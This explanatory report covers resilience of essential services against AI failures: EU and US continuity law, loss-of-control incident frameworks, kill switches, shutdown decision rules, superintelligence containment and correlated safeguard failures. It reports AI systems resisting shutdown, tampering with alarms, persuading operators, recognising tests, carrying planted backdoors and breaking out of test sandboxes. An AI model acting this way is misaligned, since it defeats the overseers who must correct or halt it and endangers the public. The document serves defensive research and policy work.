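The European Union has three main laws on keeping essential services running. They apply to serious disruptions from many causes, so they could cover an AI failure that cuts off a city's water, even though none of them is specifically about AI.

| EU law | Who it covers | What it requires | First report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators that governments designate, in 11 sectors | Assess all relevant risks; be able to withstand disruptions and recover, for example through alternative suppliers | Within 24 hours |
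| NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity | Mostly medium and large organisations, in 18 sectors | Backups, disaster recovery, crisis management, checks on suppliers | Within 24 hours |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Test continuity plans every year; plan how to leave a technology supplier | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of noticing it |

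DORA is the most specific. Each firm must set target times for restoring its functions, and larger firms that regulators select must undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years. DORA also puts the most important technology suppliers under direct EU oversight, which matters if many banks come to use the same AI provider.

The directive on critical entities is too new to have a track record. Governments had until July 2026 to designate the operators it covers, and an operator's main duties begin ten months after it is notified, so many will not have to comply until 2027. A small town's waterworks may fall outside both directives if the government hasn't designated it and it is too small for NIS2.

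The United States has no equivalent general law and relies on separate rules for each sector. The grid has mandatory reliability standards. Banks must tell their regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Since 2018, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, write an emergency plan, and review both every five years. But the guidance on running in isolation for weeks or months is voluntary for US operators.

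CISA's support for that guidance may be shrinking. Its strategy for 2030 includes building national resilience (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*), but CISA is also rolling back services for critical infrastructure (Alger, 2026, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*). The cuts affect small utilities most, because they can least afford to buy such help elsewhere.

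### How good is the evidence?

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience against AI risks "uneven and largely untested". They consider procedures for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content still at an early stage. The measures they list come from experience with disasters and attacks that didn't involve AI. That experience helps predict whether a tank or a backup will work, since neither depends on what caused the failure, but it is less useful for predicting whether operators will notice that an AI is subtly wrong and take over in time.

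Experts don't agree on what to measure. When Woollaston (2026) gathered views from more than 50 of them for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, they couldn't entirely agree on a definition of "AI resilience". A backup team took it to mean restoring what an agent had deleted, and a security team took it to mean treating the agent as a new kind of user.

The known spending is easier to list:

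| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Several causes, including technical solutions for AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects, economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Seed grants for protecting societal systems |
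| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Labelling AI-generated media, public education |

Woollaston describes all $25 billion as resilience funding, but Bengio and colleagues list resilience as only one of the causes it will support, so the amount for resilience may be much lower. The smaller commitments total less than $70 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The purpose of the money matters as much as the amount, because media labels and economic research won't help a utility keep enough operators to run its plants by hand. The table omits utilities' own spending on tanks, spare parts and training, which probably protects their customers more directly.

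Exercises have a similar gap between effort and results. GridEx, a simulated attack on the North American grid that NERC runs every two years, drew more than 15,000 participants in 2023, but attendance can't show whether anyone would restore service faster. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers recommend regular exercises with AI companies, government and other responders, and a formal review after each real incident. A plant that holds a Day Without Internet could check whether its recovery is improving by recording its output every hour, calculating the lost service and repeating the drill a year later.

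## Could these measures contain an AI system that resists?

A waterworks can rehearse for a broken AI controller because a broken controller doesn't interfere with repairs. An AI system that resists human control might tamper with the alarm or the shutdown valve, or influence the operator who decides whether to close the valve. Most safeguards have a track record only against accidents, which is a poor guide to how they would perform against an opponent.

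### Why accident rates stop applying

Suppose four independent safeguards protect a plant, and each fails 5% of the time when needed. All four would fail together about six times in a million. This estimate accounts for faults such as worn parts, but not for sabotage. An opponent can choose when to act and can tamper with the safeguards first. If it has a 50% chance of defeating each one, it would defeat all four in about 6% of attempts, 10,000 times the rate at which they would all fail by accident.

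An opponent can also try again. Ten attempts at about 6% each give it a 48% chance of succeeding at least once if nobody notices the failures. If staff notice the first failed attempt and disconnect the system, its chance stays at about 6%. Noticing failed attempts therefore matters much more against an opponent than against a sticky valve. The even chance is an invented figure, though, and no plant has maintenance records from which to estimate the real one.

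The same reasoning applies to the people in charge. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists four reasons why authorities might have to cut an AI system's electricity: the developer may be unwilling to stop the system, the developer may be unable to stop it, the system may have compromised the developer's tools, or people may not agree quickly enough that control has been lost. All four would be very unlikely to occur together in an accident, but a capable adversary would try to cause them.

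This problem least affects physical limits, such as the undersized dosing pump. The Simplex proof also holds against hostile commands, as long as the sensors work and the monitor is unaltered.

### Accidents and adversaries

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Most research on it concerns prevention, but Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out what to do afterwards. He starts by separating cases where control can be regained from cases where it cannot. Governments can plan a response to the first kind. No response helps with the second, so the useful work is to make recovery possible before an incident happens.

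He then divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, no system is working against people. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity faster than anyone can supervise. Disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem, so he recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, as in stock markets. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to each countermeasure. For these cases, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they verify that it worked.

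| Class | Infrastructure affected | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Many data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, international response |
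| 2 | Widespread, including power | Shutdowns coordinated across countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

The break-ins during tests in 2026 would probably be Class 0 at most, since staff could stop the models once they noticed. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents between Class 0 and Class 1 that need only two or three data centres shut down. An AI system that runs in more than one place probably runs in many, so the step from Class 0 to Class 1 may be large.

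Containment in this framework only halts the incident. Before officials reconnect anything, they have to remove the threat, a step he calls *threat neutralisation*, or the incident may resume. After an accident, it may be enough to switch off whatever the agents used to coordinate and restart the agents in a diagnostic safe mode. Nobody has a tested method for removing an adversarial AI. One proposal is to use another AI to hunt it down, but that AI might need as much freedom as the system it hunts. The surest method is to keep the affected equipment disconnected or replace it, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage came close to ending civilisation.

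Recovery then has to repair the damage from the response as well as from the incident. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery by more than speed, so a country that restored electricity but left emergency powers with a few people would, by his standard, have recovered badly.

The framework depends on telling accidents from adversaries, but he leaves detection and verification to later work. If officials mistake an adversary for an accident, a breaker designed for quick reset will reconnect it. If they make the opposite mistake, hospitals may stay offline while investigators look for an opponent that doesn't exist. He also counts gradual overdependence on AI as an accidental loss of control. A circuit breaker is unlikely to trip when people lose their skills over ten years, because no reading crosses a threshold on any particular day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control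 Risk* describes gradual emergence as the most likely course.

Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if they are compromised. That seems right for an agent that trades shares, but not for one that controls chlorine levels in a town's water, which needs a fail-operational design that keeps working after a fault.

### Preparing before control is lost

Two earlier frameworks focus more on the period before a crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. The researchers found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control, set up reporting channels,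 protect whistleblowers and hold regular exercises. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concentrate on what people give an AI system in the first place. Because researchers can't yet say which capabilities or tendencies lead to loss of control, their playbook works on three things that operators can decide for themselves. Take an agent that schedules maintenance at a waterworks:

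- *Deployment context* is where the agent works and what for. Drinking water is critical infrastructure, so the utility should treat the use as high-stakes and check how a failure could spread.
- *Affordances* are the resources through which the agent can affect the world. It doesn't need a connection to the safety controllers, so it shouldn't have one.
- *Permissions* are what the agent may do with those resources. It could propose a software update but leave a person to install it.

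Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to widen all three, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once triggered. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think it highly unlikely that society would then avoid such a threat forever. They give no probabilities, but as with any rare event, a small yearly chance adds up over time. At a constant 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. It is much lower if society reduces the yearly chance as it learns.

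The frameworks define loss of control differently. Suppose an AI agent disables a region's hospitals for a week and engineers then remove it at great expense. Stix and colleagues would call this "bounded" loss of control if the damage exceeds the threshold US agencies use for national-level events, and a "deviation" if it doesn't. They reserve "strict" loss of control for outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction. RAND's definition covers any failure of oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, so the hospital case probably qualifies from the first day. If an emergency law used one definition and a response plan used another, officials could be left with a plan they had no authority to carry out.

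### Who could switch it off?

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that an AI system has many possible off switches, from a single chip to a whole data centre, and that each has a different owner. An official who wants to stop an incident has to know where it comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to reach them. (San Francisco's dispatchers knew whom to call about the stuck robotaxis and still had trouble getting through.)

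Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder, with electricity as the last rung. Its four most disruptive rungs look like this, together with the harm each might do:

| What stops | Who controls it | Problem for the authorities | Likely harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI model | Developer | Some copies may run on other companies' machines | Services built on the model fail |
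| One data centre | Its operator | A court order against an unwilling operator takes time | Its other customers lose service too |
| Network connections | Many private companies | Legal powers are untested, and every company has to act | Payments, deliveries and hospitals may be disrupted |
| Grid power | Utility or grid operator | Backup power keeps the computers running | A wider cut affects homes and medical equipment |

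The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. If the companies refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts. Developers' own halt systems can work in seconds, but only on machines the developer controls. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm has adapted a licensed model and runs it in rented data-centre space, so the original developer cannot halt it.

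An order to cut the power would matter most in intermediate cases like this one. Gentler steps should be enough for a weaker system, and in a civilisational emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can re-establish itself elsewhere before the order takes effect.

Existing emergency powers over the grid were not designed to contain AI systems. In October 2026, a US order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to switch to their backup supplies to prevent blackouts, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). A data centre that follows such an order keeps computing. An abrupt shutdown could also unbalance the grid, as the data centres in Virginia did.

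The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). That is a far lower bar than Gruetzemacher's, so officials could act earlier but would have more chances to act by mistake. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In late November, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before its newly elected members take over in January (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect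 how to carry out that decision.

No American law reaches a data centre in another country. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI system had spread around the world. He considered shutting down the global internet, releasing AI tools to fight the system, and setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground. None looked reliable. The internet has no central switch, and losing it would cripple emergency services and the response itself. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly concludes that shutdown is fairly straightforward while AI systems stay in data centres, but that it is unclear whether it would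 be feasible once they have left.

Agreements made in advance would give governments more options. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a potential source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters, but that their emergency preparations remain underdeveloped. The two countries therefore share some concerns about AI and some gaps in their emergency planning.

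### What have officials rehearsed?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour discussion exercise about a crisis of this kind, which RAND ran four times in 2025. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

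In the first half, participants didn't know whom to respond to. They thought an attack by China seemed to require military preparations against China, while a rogue AI required rapid cooperation with China, and they saw no way to do both. They looked for steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. In every run, they wanted a channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

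They also judged that the government would be poor at shutting down machines selectively. They had no list of what to unplug first and little idea of how doing so would affect the public. Many thought an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible, but that view partly reflects the scenario, in which the agents had spread everywhere before the second half began.

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four exercises, and analysts filled the rest. The participants talked through decisions but disconnected nothing, so the exercises tested their judgement and not whether the disconnections would work. Operators have real experience of isolating plants, restarting grids and halting markets. But nobody has rehearsed a national network shutdown against an AI adversary, or shown that they could verify afterwards that the AI had been removed. Gruetzemacher's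 suggestion that good preparation would deter an AI system from seizing control is also conjecture.

### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Officials who suspect a loss of control have to decide before they are sure. A simple rule is to act if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *e* is the chance that the shutdown works, *L* is the loss it avoids if it does, and *C* is what the shutdown itself costs. They should therefore act once *p* exceeds *C*/(*e* × *L*).

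| Case | Cost | Avoided loss | Effectiveness | Act if probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Resilience halves the cost | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1% |
| More services depend on the AI | 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Officials act late | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |

Resilience appears in the second row because a town with full tanks and staff who can dose by hand loses less when officials disconnect its AI. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the public can withstand them. For the third row, *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warned that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it.

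Gruetzemacher's own, simpler threshold would allow a class of measures once the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This matches the rule only if the threat is certain and the shutdown is sure to work. With a 10% chance that the threat is real and a 50% chance that the shutdown works, the damage avoided would have to be 20 times the damage the shutdown does.

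The rule depends on inputs that nobody has measured for an AI emergency. If effectiveness could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the avoided loss anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 100%. Very large losses also push the threshold so low that almost any rumour would justify a shutdown. For example, if officials count human extinction as a loss of a million, the threshold falls to 1 in 500,000.

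The rule also compares a shutdown only with doing nothing. Suppose officials could instead disconnect one data centre, at a cost of 0.01 and with a 20% chance of success. If they can choose only one of the two, disconnecting the data centre is better until the probability passes about 3.3%, but the rule already permits the large shutdown at 2%.

False alarms can undermine the rule even when the inputs are right. Suppose a real loss of control happens once a century, and a warning system has a 90% chance of catching it but also raises 30 false alarms a century. Each alarm has a 2.9% chance of being real, which is above the 2% threshold, so officials should shut down every time. Over a century, the shutdowns cost about 31 and avoid a loss of 45 on average. But *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) warns that a mistaken intervention erodes trust, making people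 less likely to order or obey the next one. If slower compliance cuts effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.3, the avoided loss drops to 27 and the threshold rises to 3.3%, so officials following the rule would ignore the same alarm. Preparing the public for shutdowns would help here too. If it halved the cost, the threshold would fall to 1.7%.

An adversarial AI system may influence the evidence officials use to estimate *p*, and the arithmetic can't account for this. Officials therefore need some evidence that the system can't influence, such as readings that a person takes by hand.

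### Could anything hold against a superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no containment would hold a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every task. Defenders can block only the routes they have thought of. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. People know all the rules of chess but only some of the rules of biology, computers and their own minds, so a superintelligence could use effects that its guards had never heard of.

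Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would get only one try at containing a hostile superintelligence. Engineers made aircraft and reactors safer by studying the ones that failed, but if containment fails, there may be nobody left to study the failure. Practice on weaker systems is a limited substitute, since the defence has to work the first time it is used against a superintelligence.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, which summarises a RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that a superintelligence would still be subject to physics, mathematics and the limits of computation. Similarly, no chess program can win with only a king, however well it plays. Defenders therefore don't have to outthink the system if they can build safeguards that rely on these limits.

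Their clearest example is the one-time pad, a cipher that shifts each letter of a message by a secret random amount and never reuses a key. A four-letter message has 456,976 possible keys, all equally likely, so the coded text fits "OPEN" as well as "SHUT". No amount of intelligence can recover the message from the coded text alone. The protection ends if the key leaks, so people have to carry and guard it.

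Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that people are a weak point, but doubt that an AI could count on persuading them. If three officials must all approve an action, and an AI has an independent 20% chance of persuading each, it persuades all three only 0.8% of the time. Otherwise, at least one refuses and can raise the alarm. If the officials tend to be persuaded by the same arguments, the chance of persuading all three could be as high as 20%. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their case as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect defence. They hope to slow attacks down, make them take more resources and make them easier to detect.

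If they are right, the benefit would be large. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about the RAND report, notes that defences that could stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one that faithfully obeyed a criminal or a hostile state.

The reply is convincing for particular things, such as a coded message or a valve that can only be turned by hand. It is much less convincing for a whole society, where there are many routes to harm and such limits block few of them. Gruetzemacher proposes that every large power plant keep a physical shutdown that no computer can bypass, and that robots stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. Somebody would have to install these safeguards before they were needed and keep them in working order. The Saudi petrochemical plant also had a physical key switch, but staff had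 left it in the wrong position.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for a system already far beyond human ability. It doesn't establish how capable a system must be before containment fails, and defences that would eventually fail against a superintelligence might still stop the weaker systems that come first. Vermeer co-wrote the optimistic reply, but his view is close to theirs on a hostile system that has already spread worldwide. He thinks existing tools probably couldn't stop one, so he prioritises preventing that situation.

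## How do these measures complement alignment and technical robustness?

Alignment changes what an AI system tries to do, technical robustness changes how often it makes mistakes, isolation changes what it can reach, and fail-safes and reserves change how much damage follows. If nobody can stop a hostile AI system that has already spread, the best protection is not to create one. That requires alignment, which fail-safes and reserves can't replace. But even a well-aligned system can't help a town that has lost its connection to the system's vendor.

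| Failure | Alignment | Technical robustness | Isolation | Fail-safes and reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the controller misjudges a storm | No help | Makes it rarer | Keeps it to one plant | Limit the dose, supply clean water |
| Wrong aim: less corrosion at any price | Corrects the aim | No help | Protects the alarms and other plants | Limit the dose, supply clean water |
| Supplier outage: the vendor's data centre fails | No help | No help | No help, unless the AI runs on site | Keep the plant running |
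| Misuse: an attacker plans a break-in with a chatbot | Makes the chatbot refuse | Makes the refusal harder to get around | No help if the attacker runs their own copy | Limit the dose, supply clean water |
| Slow dependence: operators forget how to dose by hand | No help | No help | No help | Help only if staff practise |

In the misuse row, "alignment" is ambiguous because the developer and the user want different things. A chatbot aligned with its user would help an attacker, so alignment prevents misuse only if the developer's wishes come first.

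Bloomfield and Rushby call slow dependence a chronic risk, as opposed to an acute one such as an explosion, and they want planners to consider how the two kinds interact. Operators who have forgotten how to set a dose do no harm on an ordinary day. But when the controller misjudges a storm, this chronic problem has already removed the manual fallback that guards against an acute one.

### When do two safeguards multiply?

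Suppose the waterworks has an automatic trip that fails in 1% of overdoses and a night operator who misses 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1% × 5% = 0.05% of overdoses, or one in 2,000.

Suppose the trip and the operator's screen use the same pH probe, which is stuck on 0.5% of occasions. The trip still fails 1% of the time overall and the operator 5%, but on 0.5% of occasions they fail together because of the probe. Their other failures, 0.5% and 4.5%, coincide by chance on about another 0.02%. Both therefore fail on about 0.52% of occasions, or one in 190, which is about ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

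Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because their individual failure rates haven't changed. The problem also changes what the utility should buy. Halving the operator's misses through better training lowers joint failure only from 0.52% to 0.51%, while halving the probe's failures lowers it to about 0.27%.

Safety engineers often estimate shared failures with a *beta factor*, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. If two identical components each fail with probability *p*, then

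probability that both fail ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that both components fail by coincidence. With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, the total is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% for independent components. Adding a third identical component would nearly eliminate the coincidental failures, but the 0.1% from shared failures would remain however many copies the plant installed.

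For industrial equipment, engineers estimate β by checking, for example, whether the components have separate cables, different manufacturers and different maintenance crews. AI has no established equivalent. Even for ordinary software, Bloomfield and Rushby think it is very difficult to say how much a second, independently developed version improves reliability, though they think it surely does.

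Anthropic found that two of its safeguards against biological weapons had failed from the same cause. Its classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content, should have blocked harmful exchanges and recorded suspicious ones for review. But from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both functions on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people went unprotected. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too loosely to stop someone with bad intentions.

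The setting did not affect the raw transcripts, so Anthropic could later have Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people were trying to make the models misbehave.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Developers usually combine several alignment techniques, partly in the hope that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine how far that hope is justified. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if they always failed under the same conditions.

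They took seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them, and worked through the combinations by argument, using published research. They ran no experiments and call the analysis highly exploratory. Here are their judgements for five of the techniques and four of the conditions:

| Technique | The model pretends to be aligned from early on | AI systems collude | Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations |
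|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate the model's answers | At risk | Not at risk | At risk | At risk |
| AI feedback: another model rates them by written rules | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Debate: two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | Not at risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |
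| Representation engineering: researchers find and alter the model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | At risk | Not at risk | Not at risk | At risk |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train their models. They also share two weaknesses that the table omits. The first is that a sudden jump in capability could leave the supervisor unable to judge the new model. The second is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas. A company that adds AI feedback to human feedback therefore gets much less extra protection than the multiplication suggests.

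Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only the condition in the last column clearly threatens both. However, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model that anyone had trained with debate. They thought only one of the seven techniques, "Scientist AI", was unaffected by that condition. This proposed system would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. They expected it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to build something else.

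Counting the cells does not measure β, because some of these conditions may be far more likely than others. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. For iterated amplification, a technique in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to solve, they treat deception and collusion as a problem in their text but not in their table. Firmer evidence comes from an experiment they cite, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. Three standard techniques used together failed to remove the behaviour.

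Tests of alignment can share a weakness as well. In March 2026, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the alignment tests, fearing they were less sensitive than Anthropic thought because the model might recognise that it was being tested. A model that can do this may behave well in every test, so running many different tests would add little evidence that it is aligned.

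Dung and Mai considered only techniques that shape the model itself, but they called monitoring and other outside controls promising additional layers because they work so differently. A dosing pump with a physical limit has this advantage. It can fail because of wear, or because somebody installs a larger pump, but its limit does not depend on whether the AI's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

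A software monitor is less independent of alignment training than a physical fail-safe is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a separate checking component where a result is hard to produce but simpler to check. Training by feedback also relies on results being easier to check than to produce. A chemical dose is easy to check, whatever produced it. But finding sabotage in 10,000 lines of code may be about as hard as writing the code, so both the monitor and the feedback that trained the model may miss it.

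### Why halting works better on a model that accepts it

A better-aligned, more robust AI causes fewer emergencies, so the automatic shutdown has fewer chances to fail, as in the calculation for industrial plants. Fewer shutdowns also make operators less likely to weaken this safeguard. Operators whose plant shuts down every week will be tempted to raise the limit that triggers a shutdown.

For software agents, the most common fail-safe is an order to halt, and its reliability depends on whether the model accepts shutdown. Suppose a halt order stops 99.9% of models that accept shutdown but only half of those that resist it. If 1% of models resist, the order fails about 0.6% of the time, and about five-sixths of those failures come from models that resist, so improving the halt system for models that accept shutdown would do little to reduce failures.

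The true figure is probably worse, because companies mostly need to halt misbehaving models, which are more likely to resist. If 20% of these models resist, the order to halt fails 10% of the time. A company that rehearsed only on well-behaved models would have measured a failure rate of 0.1%.

Acceptance of shutdown is therefore most valuable if it persists when the model's other aims are wrong. A controller whose only aim is to limit corrosion has a reason to avoid being switched off, since corrosion will increase once it stops. Dung and Mai mention a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to train agents that would not resist shutdown. Such an agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. The controller would prefer less corrosion to more over an hour, or over a year, but it would have no preference between running for an hour and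 running for a year. It would therefore have little reason to spend effort on staying switched on.

Dung and Mai say it is not yet clear whether, or when, current training methods will produce AI systems that resist shutdown. They suggest keeping methods like Thornley's in reserve and switching to them if resistance becomes a serious problem. Such methods would need to be developed and tested beforehand. Switching would also mean training new models, which would not help with a resistant model that is already running.

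### Time to correct a wrong aim

Containment helps alignment in return by limiting the harm that alignment errors cause. Suppose the vendor's controller, which gives too much weight to preventing corrosion, causes one overdose a month across its fifty towns, and the vendor needs three months to find the fault and retrain it. Three more overdoses will happen in the meantime, but a physical limit on each pump will keep them far smaller.

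The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests show that known alignment problems can cause harm when isolation fails. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both of these model problems in documents published with earlier models. In a sealed test, the same behaviour would have harmed nobody and still given researchers more evidence.

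The layers in those tests were not independent either. One set-up mistake removed the isolation and made the prompt's claim of no internet access false, which also made it harder for the models to judge how to act. The filters that block hacking in public versions were also off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

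In one of the four break-ins, alignment also helped after isolation had failed, because the model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The extra time is useful only if somebody notices the problem. In its March review, METR said it would have been less confident if it had not known that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks with no major incident. At that time, nobody had discovered the January break-in by an early version of the model. METR's statement was still correct because it referred to the public model, but a record with no known incidents is weaker evidence when nobody has searched the logs.

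### What if the models are safe mainly because they are weak?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models as low, up from very low in February, as Constantin notes. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that if a model is misaligned, safeguards will probably prevent the worst harm.

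In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

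The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. An outside team with more access might have been either more reassured or less. Still, the review's conclusion gives the most weight to the models' limited capabilities, the one protection that developers are working to remove.

That protection is also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out advanced research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for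 Anthropic's July models, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to such research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

Growing AI capability can weaken several safeguards at once, because each depends on something the AI cannot do. An alignment test works if the model can't recognise it, a sandbox works if the model can't find a new flaw in it, and a monitor works if the model can't disguise its actions. Suppose each safeguard fails 1% of the time with today's model and 10% of the time with the next one. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that all three fail rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

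Technical robustness will probably improve as models do, at least on familiar work. Mythos 5 solved tasks that none of the public models METR had tested could solve, but it still sometimes misread subtle instructions. As models get better, people will presumably give them larger jobs, so each remaining error could do more damage.

Much of the safety that now comes from models' limited capability would have to come from alignment instead, and the evidence for alignment would have to improve accordingly. Anthropic's wording suggests that safeguards can't fully make up for bad alignment. It considers catastrophic harm "likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. One possible reason is that Anthropic uses Claude to search for Claude's misbehaviour. If the model and its monitor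 share a flaw, the monitor may miss the misbehaviour that the flaw causes.

Isolating an AI system by removing a connection will become safer than filtering that connection, because each stronger model might get through the filter. If a maintenance agent's machine has no link to the safety controllers, the operator has less to retest.

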